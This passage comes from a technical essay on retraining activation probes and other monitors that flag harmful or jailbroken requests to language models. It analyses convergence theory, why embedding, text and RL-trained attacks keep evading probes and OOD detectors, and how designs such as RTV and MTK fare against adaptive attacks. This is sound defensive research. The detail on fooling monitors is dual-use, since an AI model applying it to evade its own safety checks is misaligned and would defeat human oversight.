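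This suggests deploying a random mixture of the probes from all rounds. In the invented example used earlier to explain how to measure progress, Probe 3 caught 2% of Attack 4, while Probes 0, 1 and 2 caught 45%, 25% and 40%. A defender who chose among the four at random would catch 28% on average. The false positive rate would stay at 1%, because each request would still face only one probe. However, the red team aimed Attack 4 at Probe 3 alone. If an attacker can find one attack that fools all four probes, choosing at random doesn't help the defender. How well randomised or secret monitors work in practice is a separate question.

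Even full fictitious play can converge very slowly. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) states that the classical proof implies a distance from equilibrium of at most order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ after $t$ rounds, where $m$ and $n$ are the two players' numbers of strategies. With 10 strategies each, halving this bound takes about 260,000 ($2^{18}$) times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a much faster rate of $t^{-1/2}$, at which halving the bound would take four times as many rounds.

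*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved the conjecture using a game in which ties between equally good moves were always broken in the worst way for convergence. Wang then found a 10-by-10 game in which play converges more slowly than Karlin's rate, with no ties after the first step. Karlin's rate still holds for some special games, including a generalisation of rock-paper-scissors, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026).

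The guarantee also depends on the game being zero-sum. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium. The contest over a probe is close to zero-sum if the defender fixes the false positive rate and both sides care only about the share of requests that yield an unflagged harmful answer. It is further from zero-sum if the defender also weighs computing costs or the attacker also weighs the quality of the answers.

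### The double-oracle method

The double-oracle method keeps the full history too, but it doesn't weight all past moves equally. As *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) describes it, each round has the same steps. Applied to probes, they would be:

1. List all the probes and attacks found so far, and measure how each attack does against each probe.
2. Compute the best random mixture of probes and the best random mixture of attacks from these lists.
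3. Have the red team search for the best new attack against the mixture of probes, and fit the best new probe against the mixture of attacks.
4. Add both to the lists. Stop when neither improves on the mixtures.

In a finite game this process has to end, because every round before the last adds a new strategy to the lists. But the number of rounds can be exponential, as the title of the 2024 paper indicates.

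A red team never finds the exact best attack, so the method must tolerate some error. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves that if each response is within $\epsilon$ of the best one, the method still reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching strategies. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) extends the method to games with infinitely many strategies, provided payoffs change smoothly enough. A probe's score is continuous, but the decision to flag a request jumps at the threshold, so this result applies only if the defender defines the payoff by the score.

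| Procedure | The attacker responds to | The defender responds to | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating best responses | The latest classifier | The latest attack | May never settle, even if a robust classifier exists |
| Probe retraining loop | The latest probe | All past attacks, weighted equally | Limited number of successful attacks, but only under strong conditions |
| Fictitious play | All past probes, weighted equally | All past attacks, weighted equally | Average payoffs approach the value of a finite zero-sum game |
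| Double oracle | The best mixture of past probes | The best mixture of past attacks | Ends at an equilibrium of a finite zero-sum game |

For a defender, the main attraction of the double-oracle method is its stopping rule. If the red team can't improve on its current mixture of attacks, the defender has an estimate of how well the best attacker would do. But both fictitious play and the double-oracle method converge to the value of the game, which could be a 90% success rate for the attacker.

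### Limits on the number of successful attacks

Another branch of theory concerns how many times an attacker can succeed before the defender has learned enough. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a setting very close to the probe retraining loop. The attacker knows the current classifier and tries to fool it. After each success, the defender sees the attacked example with its correct label and updates the classifier.

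Their result relies on the mistake bound of the defender's learning algorithm. This is the largest number of mistakes the algorithm can make on any sequence of examples, provided some classifier of the chosen type labels the whole sequence correctly. If one classifier withstands every possible attack, the attacks form such a sequence, so the number of successful attacks can't exceed the mistake bound. This limit holds however the attacker searches, even if the attacker changes methods halfway through.

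But the bound may be infinite. Suppose a probe flags an input when a single number exceeds a threshold, and the threshold has $n$ possible values. A defender who learns as efficiently as possible makes at most about $\log_2 n$ mistakes, and Montasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of permitted changes an attacker can force about half that many. With a million possible thresholds, the attacker can force roughly 10 to 20 mistakes. With infinitely many, there is no limit, because the attacker can always find a point in the gap between the known benign and known harmful examples. A finite limit therefore requires some minimum gap.

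For a linear probe, that gap is the margin. Label harmful activations $y = +1$ and benign ones $y = -1$. Suppose some unit vector $u$ satisfies $y\,(u \cdot a) \ge g$ for every benign activation and every harmful activation that the attacker can reach, and that no activation is longer than $R$. The probe here has no constant term $b$, but a defender can restore it by appending a 1 to every activation.

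In each round the defender chooses the shortest weight vector $w$ that satisfies $y\,(w \cdot a) \ge 1$ for every stored activation. This is the maximum-margin probe, because its margin on the stored data is at least $1/\|w\|$ and a shorter $w$ makes that larger. The limit on failures then follows in three steps:

1. The vector $u/g$ satisfies the conditions in every round, and its length is $1/g$. The shortest suitable vector can't be longer, so $\|w\|^2 \le 1/g^2$ always.
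2. An attack fools the current probe $w_t$ if its activation $a$ has $w_t \cdot a \le 0$. After the refit, $w_{t+1} \cdot a \ge 1$, so $(w_{t+1} - w_t) \cdot a \ge 1$. Since $a$ is no longer than $R$, the weight vector must have moved by at least $1/R$.
3. The new vector also satisfies all the old conditions, and $w_t$ was the shortest vector that did. The vectors that satisfy the old conditions form a convex set, and moving a distance $s$ from the shortest point of a convex set to another point in it adds at least $s^2$ to the squared length. Each failure therefore adds at least $1/R^2$ to $\|w\|^2$.

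After $M$ failures the squared length is at least $M/R^2$, but it can't exceed $1/g^2$. Hence

$$M \le \left(\frac{R}{g}\right)^2$$

If the margin is half of $R$, the attacker can succeed at most 4 times. If it is a hundredth of $R$, the limit is 10,000. Seventy successes would rule out only margins above $R/\sqrt{70}$, or about $0.12R$, so even in this favourable setting 70 rounds provide little evidence about whether a robust linear probe exists.

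This derivation is an illustration and not a model of the 70-round experiment. Bailey and colleagues used an MLP and an ensemble of mean-difference probes, neither of which is a maximum-margin linear probe. They also set the threshold by the false positive rate, while the derivation puts it at zero. Nobody has shown that a single direction separates all benign activations from all the harmful ones that an attacker can reach, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that one does.

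The same limit holds for a much simpler defender. The perceptron, an early learning algorithm, stores no examples. It adds each harmful activation it misses to its weight vector and subtracts each benign one it wrongly flags. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives a short proof of Novikoff's 1962 theorem that the perceptron makes at most $(R/g)^2$ mistakes. The same attack can fool it more than once, but the repeats count toward this cap. The guarantee therefore needs the margin but doesn't require keeping old attacks, as long as each update builds on the previous weights. *Efficient Online Large-Margin Classification via Dual Certificates* (2025) notes that carefully built examples force the perceptron to make about that many mistakes, so its cap can't be much improved.

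If no probe separates everything, the limit weakens and eventually becomes useless. Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove a version for the perceptron that compares it with any fixed probe $u$ of length at most 1:

$$M \le \left(\frac{R}{g} + \sqrt{L}\right)^2$$

Here $L$ is the total amount by which $u$ falls short of the margin $g$ on the examples that the perceptron got wrong. Each of those examples that also fools $u$ adds at least 1 to $L$. With $R/g = 10$, the cap is 100 when $L = 0$ and 400 when $L = 100$. If the attacker can keep producing attacks that fool even the best fixed probe, $L$ grows without limit and so does the cap. Montasser and colleagues leave the corresponding case open in their analysis of successful attacks.

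Under the same assumption that a perfect classifier exists, a defender who wants to stop retraining and deploy can keep updating until one classifier has survived enough attacks in a row. That classifier will probably have a low error rate against the same attacker. The guarantee doesn't extend to a stronger attacker or to one who learns, so a long run of failed attacks by one red team is evidence only about how the classifier performs against that team.

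### How the answer depends on the detector

A toy case shows how much the number of rounds can depend on the type of detector. Suppose all benign activations lie at the origin and harmful activations lie at distance 3 from it along each axis, in both directions. In $d$ dimensions, this gives $2d$ harmful regions.

The defender uses an ensemble of mean-difference probes and adds one direction per round. Each direction runs from the origin to the region the latest attack used, and the probe flags activations that lie more than 1.5 along it. Each direction catches only one region, so the attacker moves to a new one. The defender needs 4 rounds in 2 dimensions and 8,192 rounds in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Llama-3-8B.

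After 70 of those 8,192 rounds, the ensemble would cover less than 1% of the regions. Its recall on fresh attacks would stay at 0% until it covers the last region and the attacker has none left to exploit. The lack of a trend over 70 rounds therefore can't rule out this kind of convergence, though a defender could hardly wait that long.

The margin argument gives the same count. Suppose a single probe has one input per region, equal to how far the activation lies along that half of the axis. Benign activations always score 0, so the defender only needs harmful ones to score at least 1, which takes a weight of $1/3$ on each of the $2d$ inputs. The squared length of the full weight vector is then $2d/9$. Each failure adds at least $1/R^2 = 1/9$ to the squared length, so the attacker can succeed at most $2d$ times. The margin limit has no explicit term for the number of dimensions, but more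 dimensions allow more separate regions, which shrinks the margin.

A detector that measures distance from the origin needs only one round. After seeing one attack at distance 3, the defender flags everything beyond 1.5, which covers all 8,192 regions at once. The attacks and activations are the same as before, but this detector happens to match how harmful activations differ from benign ones.

Finally, suppose the attacker can also produce harmful activations at the origin, exactly where the benign ones are. A detector that reads only these activations cannot tell the two apart, so it will either miss the attack or flag every benign request. More rounds, more capacity and random mixtures do not make them distinguishable.

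### Earlier detectors for image classifiers

Researchers have attacked and defended similar detectors on image classifiers. In February 2017 Metzen and colleagues trained detectors on a classifier's activations to spot manipulated images, and proposed a way to train them against attacks on the detector itself. That November, Carlini and Wagner published a paper on bypassing ten detection methods. In 2024 Bailey and colleagues tested a newer design, with 52 linear probes across the layers of an image classifier. Attacks that targeted only the classifier's output left the early-layer probes mostly accurate, but attacks that also targeted the probes cut most probes' accuracy to 0%. These results are old or small and come from a different kind of model, so they are only weak evidence about language models.

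## Why can attackers keep finding activations that the probe misses?

Two explanations fit the 70-round experiment, and they call for different responses from a defender. The abundance explanation is that a model can represent harmfulness in so many ways that no training set of practical size covers them all. The attack-marks explanation is that retraining teaches the probe to recognise traces that past attacks left in the activations, but little about harmfulness. If this second explanation is right, better training data or a better probe might succeed where 70 rounds of the same training failed.

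Bailey and colleagues favour the abundance explanation, which is that many different activations can produce the same harmful behaviour. However, much of their evidence also fits the explanation that retrained probes learn to recognise the marks of particular attacks, and other results show that attackers can't reshape activations however they like.

### Where the attacked activations went

Bailey and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to plot activations from successive rounds of retraining in two dimensions. They took the activations from the last prompt token at layer 22. Activations for the attacked harmful requests lay among those for benign requests and moved around within that cluster as retraining went on. This pattern would be expected if many regions of activations evade the probe, since the attacker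 should then find a new region each time the defender covers an old one.

But the plot shows only two of 4,096 dimensions, and its axes came from benign and unattacked harmful activations. If an attack moves activations in a direction along which neither group varies much, the plot won't show the movement, and points that overlap in it could be far apart. This may have happened, since attacks aimed at probes did not fool OOD detectors and so must have produced unusual activations. Running an OOD detector on the attacks from every round would show whether they were really inside the benign cluster.

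### Transfer between monitors

Testing an attack on monitors it was not designed to fool gives better evidence about where obfuscated activations lie. The table shows the general pattern Bailey and colleagues found with embedding attacks, though results varied between pairs of monitors.

| Attack aimed at | Input-based probes | Generation-based probes | OOD detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-based probes | Often fooled | Not fooled | Not fooled |
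| Generation-based probes | Fooled | Often fooled | Not fooled |
| Gaussian OOD detector | Fooled | Much less affected | Fooled |

Attacks that fool an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector also fool input-based probes, but the reverse isn't true. Bailey and colleagues speculate that the reason is geometric. A probe divides activations into two sides, so an attack can cross to the benign side and still land far from any normal activation. An OOD detector draws a boundary around the benign activations, so an attack has to land among them, where a probe also gives low scores.

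They saw the same asymmetry with backdoors, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. One attacker trained the model to produce activations that out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors would not flag, but did not train it against harmfulness probes. The backdoor still partly evaded new probes that the defender fitted to the finished model. Generation-based probes were again harder to evade.

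These results are good evidence that a model can behave harmfully while its activations look ordinary by a general measure of distance. They don't show that such activations can't be separated from benign ones, because a general measure can miss a large shift in a single direction. The Gaussian detector adds up squared deviations over all 4,096 dimensions. If benign activations at one layer followed a Gaussian distribution exactly, this sum would average 4,096, and a threshold of about 4,310 would flag 1% of them. An otherwise typical activation could move 14 standard deviations along one direction, which adds $14^2 = 196$ to the sum, and still stay below that threshold. A linear probe pointing in that direction would easily detect the shift. Real activations aren't exactly Gaussian, but the calculation illustrates how large a shift this kind of detector can miss.

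The transfer of attacks between probes is weaker evidence of how many activations a probe misses. Logistic-regression and MLP probes trained on the same examples may miss the same activations because of flaws in that training data. Probe design also seems to matter. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) trained language models to evade monitors, and the evasion also worked on unseen monitors of similar design, while some other designs resisted it.

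### Many directions for one behaviour

Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to its activations. Very different vectors can have the same effect, which suggests that more than one direction can control a behaviour. For example, at least 200 linearly independent vectors (none of them a combination of the others) can each make a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Bailey and colleagues say their retraining result is further evidence for earlier findings of this kind.

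Refusal has a similar variety of directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found "concept cones" of up to five dimensions in every model tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone contains every combination, with non-negative weights, of a few perpendicular vectors, and every direction inside it strengthens refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

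A single linear probe can detect a behaviour that has many directions. For example, a five-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, and a probe gives all of them a positive score if its weight vector is the sum of the cone's five perpendicular vectors. Detection is much harder when harmful activations lie on opposite sides of the benign ones, as in the toy case with thousands of separate regions.

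Directions that look distinct may also share a common part. When *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* steered models along its 11 directions, they all produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones by mistake. The paper attributes this to a shared core of refusal features, with further features for each category that affect the style of the refusal. To see how this could produce the measured similarities, suppose each direction is a common vector $h$ plus a vector $m_i$ of its own. If the $m_i$ have equal length and are perpendicular to $h$ and to one another, the cosine similarity between any two directions is

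$$\frac{\|h\|^2}{\|h\|^2 + \|m\|^2}$$

where $\|m\|$ is the length of each $m_i$. If the common and individual parts are equally long, the similarity is 0.5, in the middle of the range that the paper reports. If the individual parts are three times as long, it falls to 0.1, although every direction still contains the same $h$.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference in effect between the original and altered vectors was 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations in a Llama and a Qwen model, which the paper considers negligible. A defender who counted each altered politeness vector as a new representation of politeness would therefore be counting the same representation repeatedly.

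A model could also recognise a request as harmful and still comply, so a new way to switch off refusal is not always a new way to hide harm. This literature makes it plausible that a probe would need to cover many regions, but we can't use the number of directions it reports to estimate how many.

### Is the probe learning to recognise attacks?

The same geometry applies to the mean-difference ensemble in the 70-round experiment, where each stored direction probably reflected both the harm and the attack. If $h$ is now the average harmful activation minus the average benign one, and $m_i$ is the average shift that the attack in round $i$ caused in harmful requests, the stored direction was

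$$d_i = h + m_i$$

If the shifts were long and unrelated to one another, the 70 or so stored directions would look almost unrelated even if the model had only one harmfulness direction. The probe would miss a new attack whose shift resembled none of the old ones and cancelled the contribution of $h$ to the score.

*Training against the monitor*, a case study of two small Llama models, gives some indirect evidence that attacks leave traces in the activations whether or not the request is harmful. Both models had been trained with the aim of keeping harmfulness visible to fixed probes. The study applied attacks that lower the probes' scores to harmful and benign prompts. At the largest attack budget, the attacks changed the smaller model's activations by 82% of their normal size on benign prompts and roughly 75% on harmful ones. For the larger model, the changes were 69% on benign prompts and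 roughly 80% on harmful ones.

In the smaller model, the weights added by this training also pushed the activations towards "harmful" almost as strongly for attacked benign prompts as for attacked harmful ones. According to the study, this response could help detect attacks but could easily cause false positives. The study used only one trained model of each size, and its benign prompts did not match the harmful ones in meaning. The probes also stayed fixed, so the results don't show what a retrained probe would learn.

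A probe that detects attacks can still be useful. Ordinary users don't add optimised vectors to their requests, so flagging the marks of an attack should cause few false alarms in normal use. But such a probe may need to be trained on each new kind of mark before it can detect it.

Alternatively, the activations may still contain the harmful concept in a form the probe can't detect. *Toy model of activation obfuscation* trained a small network to use a variable in its calculations while hiding it from a linear probe at the second layer. The probe was refitted every two training steps, so rotating the activations wasn't enough to hide the variable. Logistic regression on that layer still did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.62, yet linear probes could detect the variable again in later layers. A hand-built network did the same by encoding the variable non-linearly, and a non-linear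 probe could detect it.

In that case, the defender needs a better probe rather than more attacks to train on. But information that a linear probe can't read doesn't fully explain the 70-round result, because the MLP probe failed there too. That MLP was small and read only the last prompt token, so a different non-linear probe might still have done better.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Monitoring activations would be hopeless if a model could carry out any behaviour with any activations. Bailey and colleagues found two limits on which activations a model can use for a given behaviour.

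Accuracy fell in the SQL experiment with Gemma-2-2b, mentioned earlier. The researchers chose SQL because they could check the model's work by running it, and they applied four monitors to its answers. Two were logistic-regression and MLP probes on the activations, and two used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. An embedding attack against monitors covering all 26 layers cut recall to nearly zero, and almost all the answers still contained SQL.

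The researchers then ran the queries on a test database to check whether they returned the right entries. They also varied how many layers each monitor covered, counting from the first. For all four monitors, the share of correct queries tended to fall as the number of layers grew (the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was entirely negative). For three of them, recall did not change significantly, so the extra layers reduced the attacker's accuracy without making the SQL easier to detect. The drop in accuracy was slightly larger against the monitors that used the autoencoder.

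The toy network suggests why covering more layers would help. In the hand-built version, later layers have to decode the hidden variable before they can use it, which briefly makes it readable to a linear probe. Hiding the variable this way works only if the probed layers are at least two blocks of computation apart. Networks trained to evade probes on several layers also did worse overall than those trained to evade a probe on just one. It is unknown whether something similar happened inside Gemma-2-2b.

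Attackers may also be limited in how far they can move activations without changing the model's behaviour. Bailey and colleagues searched for an embedding attack that would preserve the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations while making its activations nearly perpendicular to the original ones (a cosine similarity near zero). They measured the change in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's output probabilities are unchanged and grows as they diverge. Reducing the cosine similarity to about 0.3, the level found even between unrelated conversations, raised the KL divergence above 100 and made the output mostly incoherent. They call the result tentative because a better search might succeed.

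This does not protect a linear probe, because evading one requires a much smaller change. Suppose an activation has length 10 and its component along the probe's direction is 3. Removing that component leaves an activation of length $\sqrt{91}$, or about 9.5, whose cosine similarity to the original is about 0.95. An attacker can therefore evade the probe while staying very close to the original activation.

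### Why the cost matters more for difficult tasks

The jailbreak experiments could easily have missed a loss of ability like the one in the SQL experiment. Their grader judged only how harmful the answers were, and nobody tested whether the instructions worked, so an attack could make the model's advice subtly wrong without affecting its jailbreak rate much. According to Bailey and colleagues, the model's scores from this grader were already close to the maximum, whereas SQL was hard enough to reveal a loss of ability.

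For harmful tasks that take real skill, such as writing malware that runs, a defender should therefore also measure the share $q$ of harmful answers that work. The share of requests that get a working, unflagged answer is $j(1-r)q$, where $j$ is the jailbreak rate and $r$ is the probe's recall. In the invented example from earlier, Attack 4 got unflagged harmful answers to 87% of requests. If evasion lowered $q$ from 60% to 30%, the share of requests with working, unflagged answers would fall from 52% to 26%, even though the probe caught no more attacks.

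How much protection this gives depends on the task. An attacker who only needs a fact that the model can recite loses little by evading the probe. An attacker who can check the answers can also keep trying until one works. If each attempt independently works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five works is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. Checking is easy for code that either runs or crashes, but difficult for a laboratory procedure where a mistake could ruin weeks of work.

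Evading the probe may also reduce performance less when the attacker can retrain the model. *RL-Obfuscation* reports that its models evaded monitors and could still produce harmful content, although checking for harmful content is a weaker test of performance than running the output. The SQL result comes from one model with about 2 billion parameters, and larger models might have enough spare capacity to hide a behaviour and still perform it well.

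### How to tell the explanations apart

Mitra's control, which adds the attacks to benign requests, would test whether the retrained probe has learned to recognize marks left by the attacks instead of harmfulness. If the probe still flags only the harmful requests, it has learned something about harmfulness that it can detect despite those attacks. The defender would also have to check the model's answers to the benign requests, because an attack that makes a model comply with harmful requests could change those answers too.

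The next step would be to repeat the whole loop with attacked benign requests added to the training data and labelled as benign. The probe could then no longer separate harmful requests from benign ones by detecting an attack. If new attacks began to fail, the original training data was at fault. If they kept succeeding at the same rate, the abundance explanation would become much more likely.

The defender could also measure the harmfulness direction in each round by subtracting the average attacked benign activation from the average attacked harmful one. This cancels any shift that the attack applies equally to both groups. If the direction stays similar over many rounds, that would suggest that the model has one main representation of harmfulness and that the attacks hide it. A direction that keeps changing would support abundance.

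The subtraction might also leave almost nothing, because the attack has made the two groups nearly identical at the token the probe reads. More retraining on that token would not help then, and the defender would have to look for signs of harm in other layers or in the model's answer.

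## Would a different probe give retraining a better chance?

The 70-round experiment retrained probes that are fairly easy to fool, because the MLP and the ensemble both read only the last token of the prompt. In the ICLR version of their paper, Bailey and colleagues report that some designs are more robust than others and offer suggestions that "alleviate, but not completely fix" the weakness. A better design could leave the attacker fewer ways to evade the probe, so retraining would need fewer rounds to cover them. It could also make each new attack harder to find.

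A few detectors have done much better than the 70-round probes against an attack designed to evade them. But each has faced only about one round of such attacks, and nobody seems to have retrained one repeatedly.

### Reading the answer

An attacker can fool an input-based probe by disguising one activation, because the probe doesn't read the ones that follow. A generation-based probe reads activations throughout the answer, so the attacker has to keep up the disguise while the model writes harmful text.

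The transfer results described earlier fit this explanation. Generation-based probes, which read the model's answer, were harder to attack, although embedding attacks aimed at them still often succeeded.

These probes may not have been the best of their kind. Bailey and colleagues averaged the scores over all the answer's tokens and, for most monitors, over layers too, so many low scores could easily dilute a few high ones.

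### Combining the scores of many tokens

Suppose a probe gives each of $T$ tokens a score $s_t$. Three common ways to combine them are

$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_t s_t \qquad \text{attention: } \sum_t \alpha_t s_t$$

where the attention weights $\alpha_t$ are positive, add up to 1, and depend on the activations in a way the probe learns in training.

If 10 harmful tokens in a 200-token answer score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the mean is about 0.09, which a harmless answer could easily reach, while the maximum is 0.9. Padding the answer with harmless text lowers the mean further but leaves the maximum unchanged, so to beat a maximum-based probe the attacker has to disguise every harmful token. An attention probe can come close to the maximum if it puts most of its weight on the harmful tokens, but the attacker can then try to shift those weights too.

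The maximum token score is more prone to false alarms. If each token in a harmless 200-token answer independently had a 0.01% chance of a high score, the maximum would flag about 2% of such answers. The sliding window that Cunningham and colleagues use is a compromise, since it smooths out high scores on single tokens without averaging over the whole answer.

In *RL-Obfuscation*, monitors that used the maximum or attention remained effective, while those that used the mean or median did not. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found a similar pattern with ordinary typos. When the typos disturbed one position, a probe that read only that position lost about 12 percentage points of performance, while probes that combined tokens from the whole prompt lost at most 0.5. When the typos were spread out, an attention probe and one based on maxima each lost just under 4 points, while a linear probe lost 6.9.

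Typos are accidents, so this result is weak evidence about an attacker who optimises against the probe. But in the same paper, extra capacity at a single position did not make a probe more robust. The defender in the 70-round experiment added capacity but kept the probe at a single position, and so may have improved the wrong thing.

### Reading several layers

A probe that covers many layers might catch a concept that an attack has hidden at only one of them. Covering more layers also made the attacker's SQL less accurate in the experiment with Gemma-2-2b.

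However, an attacker with the model's weights can control many layers at once. In one demonstration, Bailey and colleagues used an embedding attack to control a harmfulness monitor's scores while the model explained how to smuggle a bomb past airport security. When they plotted the scores on a grid by token and layer, the grid formed a QR code.

Text attacks can also evade detectors that read several layers. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked four existing detectors with full knowledge of each. One of them, HiddenDetect, compares the last token's activation with a refusal direction at several layers and flags the prompt if the similarity is too high. The attack cut its detection rate to 4% on Llama 2 and 0% on Vicuna, two older open-weight models with 7 billion parameters. Another, HSF, applies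 a small neural network to the last few prompt tokens at the final layer. Its detection rate fell to 28% on Llama 2 and 0% on Vicuna.

HiddenDetect may be weak because it flags only high scores. An attacker can push the score as low as they like at every layer without being flagged. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector also flags unusually low scores, so the attacker would have to keep the score within a narrow band at each layer.

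### Pairing a probe with an OOD detector

The simplest pair flags a request if either detector does. If each has a false positive rate of 0.5%, the pair's can't exceed 1%.

A probe that reads the answer complements the Gaussian OOD detector better than an input-based probe does. In the transfer tests described earlier, attacks on the detector also fooled input-based probes, so adding one would give little extra protection. When the detector was paired with a probe that reads the answer, an attack on either tended to leave the other working. But each attack in these tests targeted only one monitor, and a real attacker who knew about both would target both.

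*Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) also found that one detector can catch attacks that another misses. One attack cut the detection rate of a detector based on principal component analysis to 17–30%, while a detector based on autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild normal activations, stayed at 100% on four of five models. No single detector did well against every attack, but an ensemble that raised an alarm when any member did was almost perfectly accurate. The paper argues that the only way to evade the ensemble is to remove the harmful information from the activations entirely, which makes the model worse at producing harmful output. A defender who relies on this argument should test it with an attack on every member at once.

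Requiring two detectors to agree makes evasion easier, because the attacker has to fool only one. JBShield, for example, computes a "toxic" score and a "jailbreak" score from the last token, each at a single layer, and flags a prompt only if both are high. In the strongest attack that *Revisiting JBShield* reports, every attacked prompt still had a high jailbreak score, but none had a high toxic score, so JBShield flagged none of them.

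Recalibrating JBShield didn't help. The researchers refitted it with between 10 and 50 examples of each kind of prompt and attacked each version afresh. The attack succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time, and adding examples did not steadily lower that rate. The new examples did not include the attack itself, so this wasn't a full round of retraining. But the rule that both scores must be high would have remained a weakness even after a full round.

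### The rebuilt JBShield detector

The same paper introduces a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). For each prompt, RTV measures the cosine similarity between the activation and a refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. The defender records the mean and covariance of these numbers for ordinary harmless prompts and, separately, for plainly harmful ones. RTV flags a prompt if its numbers are far from both groups.

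RTV therefore lets plainly harmful requests through and relies on the model to refuse them. It is meant to catch prompts that resemble neither plainly harmful requests nor harmless ones, which includes many jailbreaks. It can be calibrated without any jailbreak examples.

Using 15 numbers instead of thousands makes this kind of detector much more sensitive. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, an activation could move 14 standard deviations in one direction without being flagged. With 15 independent Gaussian features, the squared distance averages 15 and the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is about 30.6. A shift of 4 standard deviations in one feature adds 16, which takes an otherwise typical prompt over the threshold. But RTV can't detect changes that leave all 15 numbers the same.

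At a 5% false positive rate, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 81% of them. Those prompts were designed to fool a different detector, so the more important test was a new attack on RTV by someone who knew its features, calibration data and threshold. The best version of this attack succeeded on 7% of requests. It took an average of 515 search steps per request, against 40 for the attack on JBShield, and the paper's figure of 13 times the effort is the ratio of the two.

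The model still complied about 95% of the time, so the attacker's difficulty was in evading RTV. The paper's explanation is that switching off refusal moves activations away from the refusal direction, whereas looking harmless requires moving toward it. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of that direction as the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one. By that definition, moving away from it should make a prompt look more harmless, which would help with both of the attacker's aims. The need to match 15 values across three layers at once seems a more likely obstacle, and a better search might overcome it.

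The 7% comes from about 100 requests to one model, Llama-3-8B, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 14%. The 7% also depends on the 5% false positive rate, and the attack would probably succeed more often at 1%. The attacker could change only text, and the paper leaves embedding attacks for future work. Among ordinary jailbreaks, RTV caught only 58% of those made by PAIR, a method that uses a language model to write natural-sounding prompts, while JBShield caught 77%.

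### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), the detector that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses activations from every layer but keeps only their ranking by distance, not their values. The defender first stores activations for 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, MTK sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt's last-token activation and records the average position of the ten nearest benign ones. A benign prompt should have benign neighbours throughout, so its average should be low at every layer. A jailbreak tends to be near malicious prompts at some layers and move towards benign ones later. An outlier detector, trained only on the sequences of averages from benign prompts, flags prompts with unusual sequences.

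When attackers did not target the detector itself, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks made by a standard method, at a 5% false positive rate. It wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Zhang and colleagues then attacked MTK with full knowledge of the model and the detector. On Llama 2, the attack jailbroke the model 72% of the time and MTK caught 76% of attacks. On Vicuna, the jailbreak rate was 88% and MTK caught 85%. Multiplying the jailbreak rate by the share of attacks missed gives success rates of 17% on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna, compared with averages of 60% and 88% against the four older detectors.

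The attack's calculated success rate on Llama 2 never exceeded 19% across three versions with nine settings each. MTK's detection rate fell as low as 29% in one setting, but this helped the attacker little because that setting jailbroke the model only 21% of the time.

The multiplication is correct only if MTK catches successful and failed attacks equally often, so Mitra recommends measuring detection on successful jailbreaks alone. In one setting, 38% of attacks jailbroke the model and MTK missed 48% of all attacks. The product is 18%, but the true success rate would be 38% if MTK missed every successful attack. MTK would still perform much better than the older detectors, though by a smaller margin than in the published figures.

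The attack may also have been weaker than "full knowledge" implies. Positions in a ranking change in jumps, so a search that relies on small, smooth improvements can't target them directly, and the researchers had to target substitutes, such as the distance to the stored benign activations. Ranking makes MTK harder to attack with this kind of search, but evasive prompts may still exist. A text attack with gray-box access, like that of Bailey and colleagues, could target MTK's score directly.

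### The learned Jacobian-space monitor

*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) reports a monitor that resisted a new attack, but the evidence is much weaker than for RTV or MTK. The study has one author, and this test used models with 135 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

The monitor uses the Jacobian, which measures how small changes in one layer's activation change the model's final activation. Averaging it over many texts gives a matrix $J_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. If $a_\ell$ is the layer's activation and $U$ is the matrix that turns final activations into scores for words, then $U J_\ell a_\ell$ estimates which words the activation makes more likely. The simplest version of the monitor checks the top-ranked words at the last prompt token and raises an alarm if enough of them are safety-related. Text attacks evaded it easily. A stronger version uses a logistic regression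 fitted to word counts from every layer.

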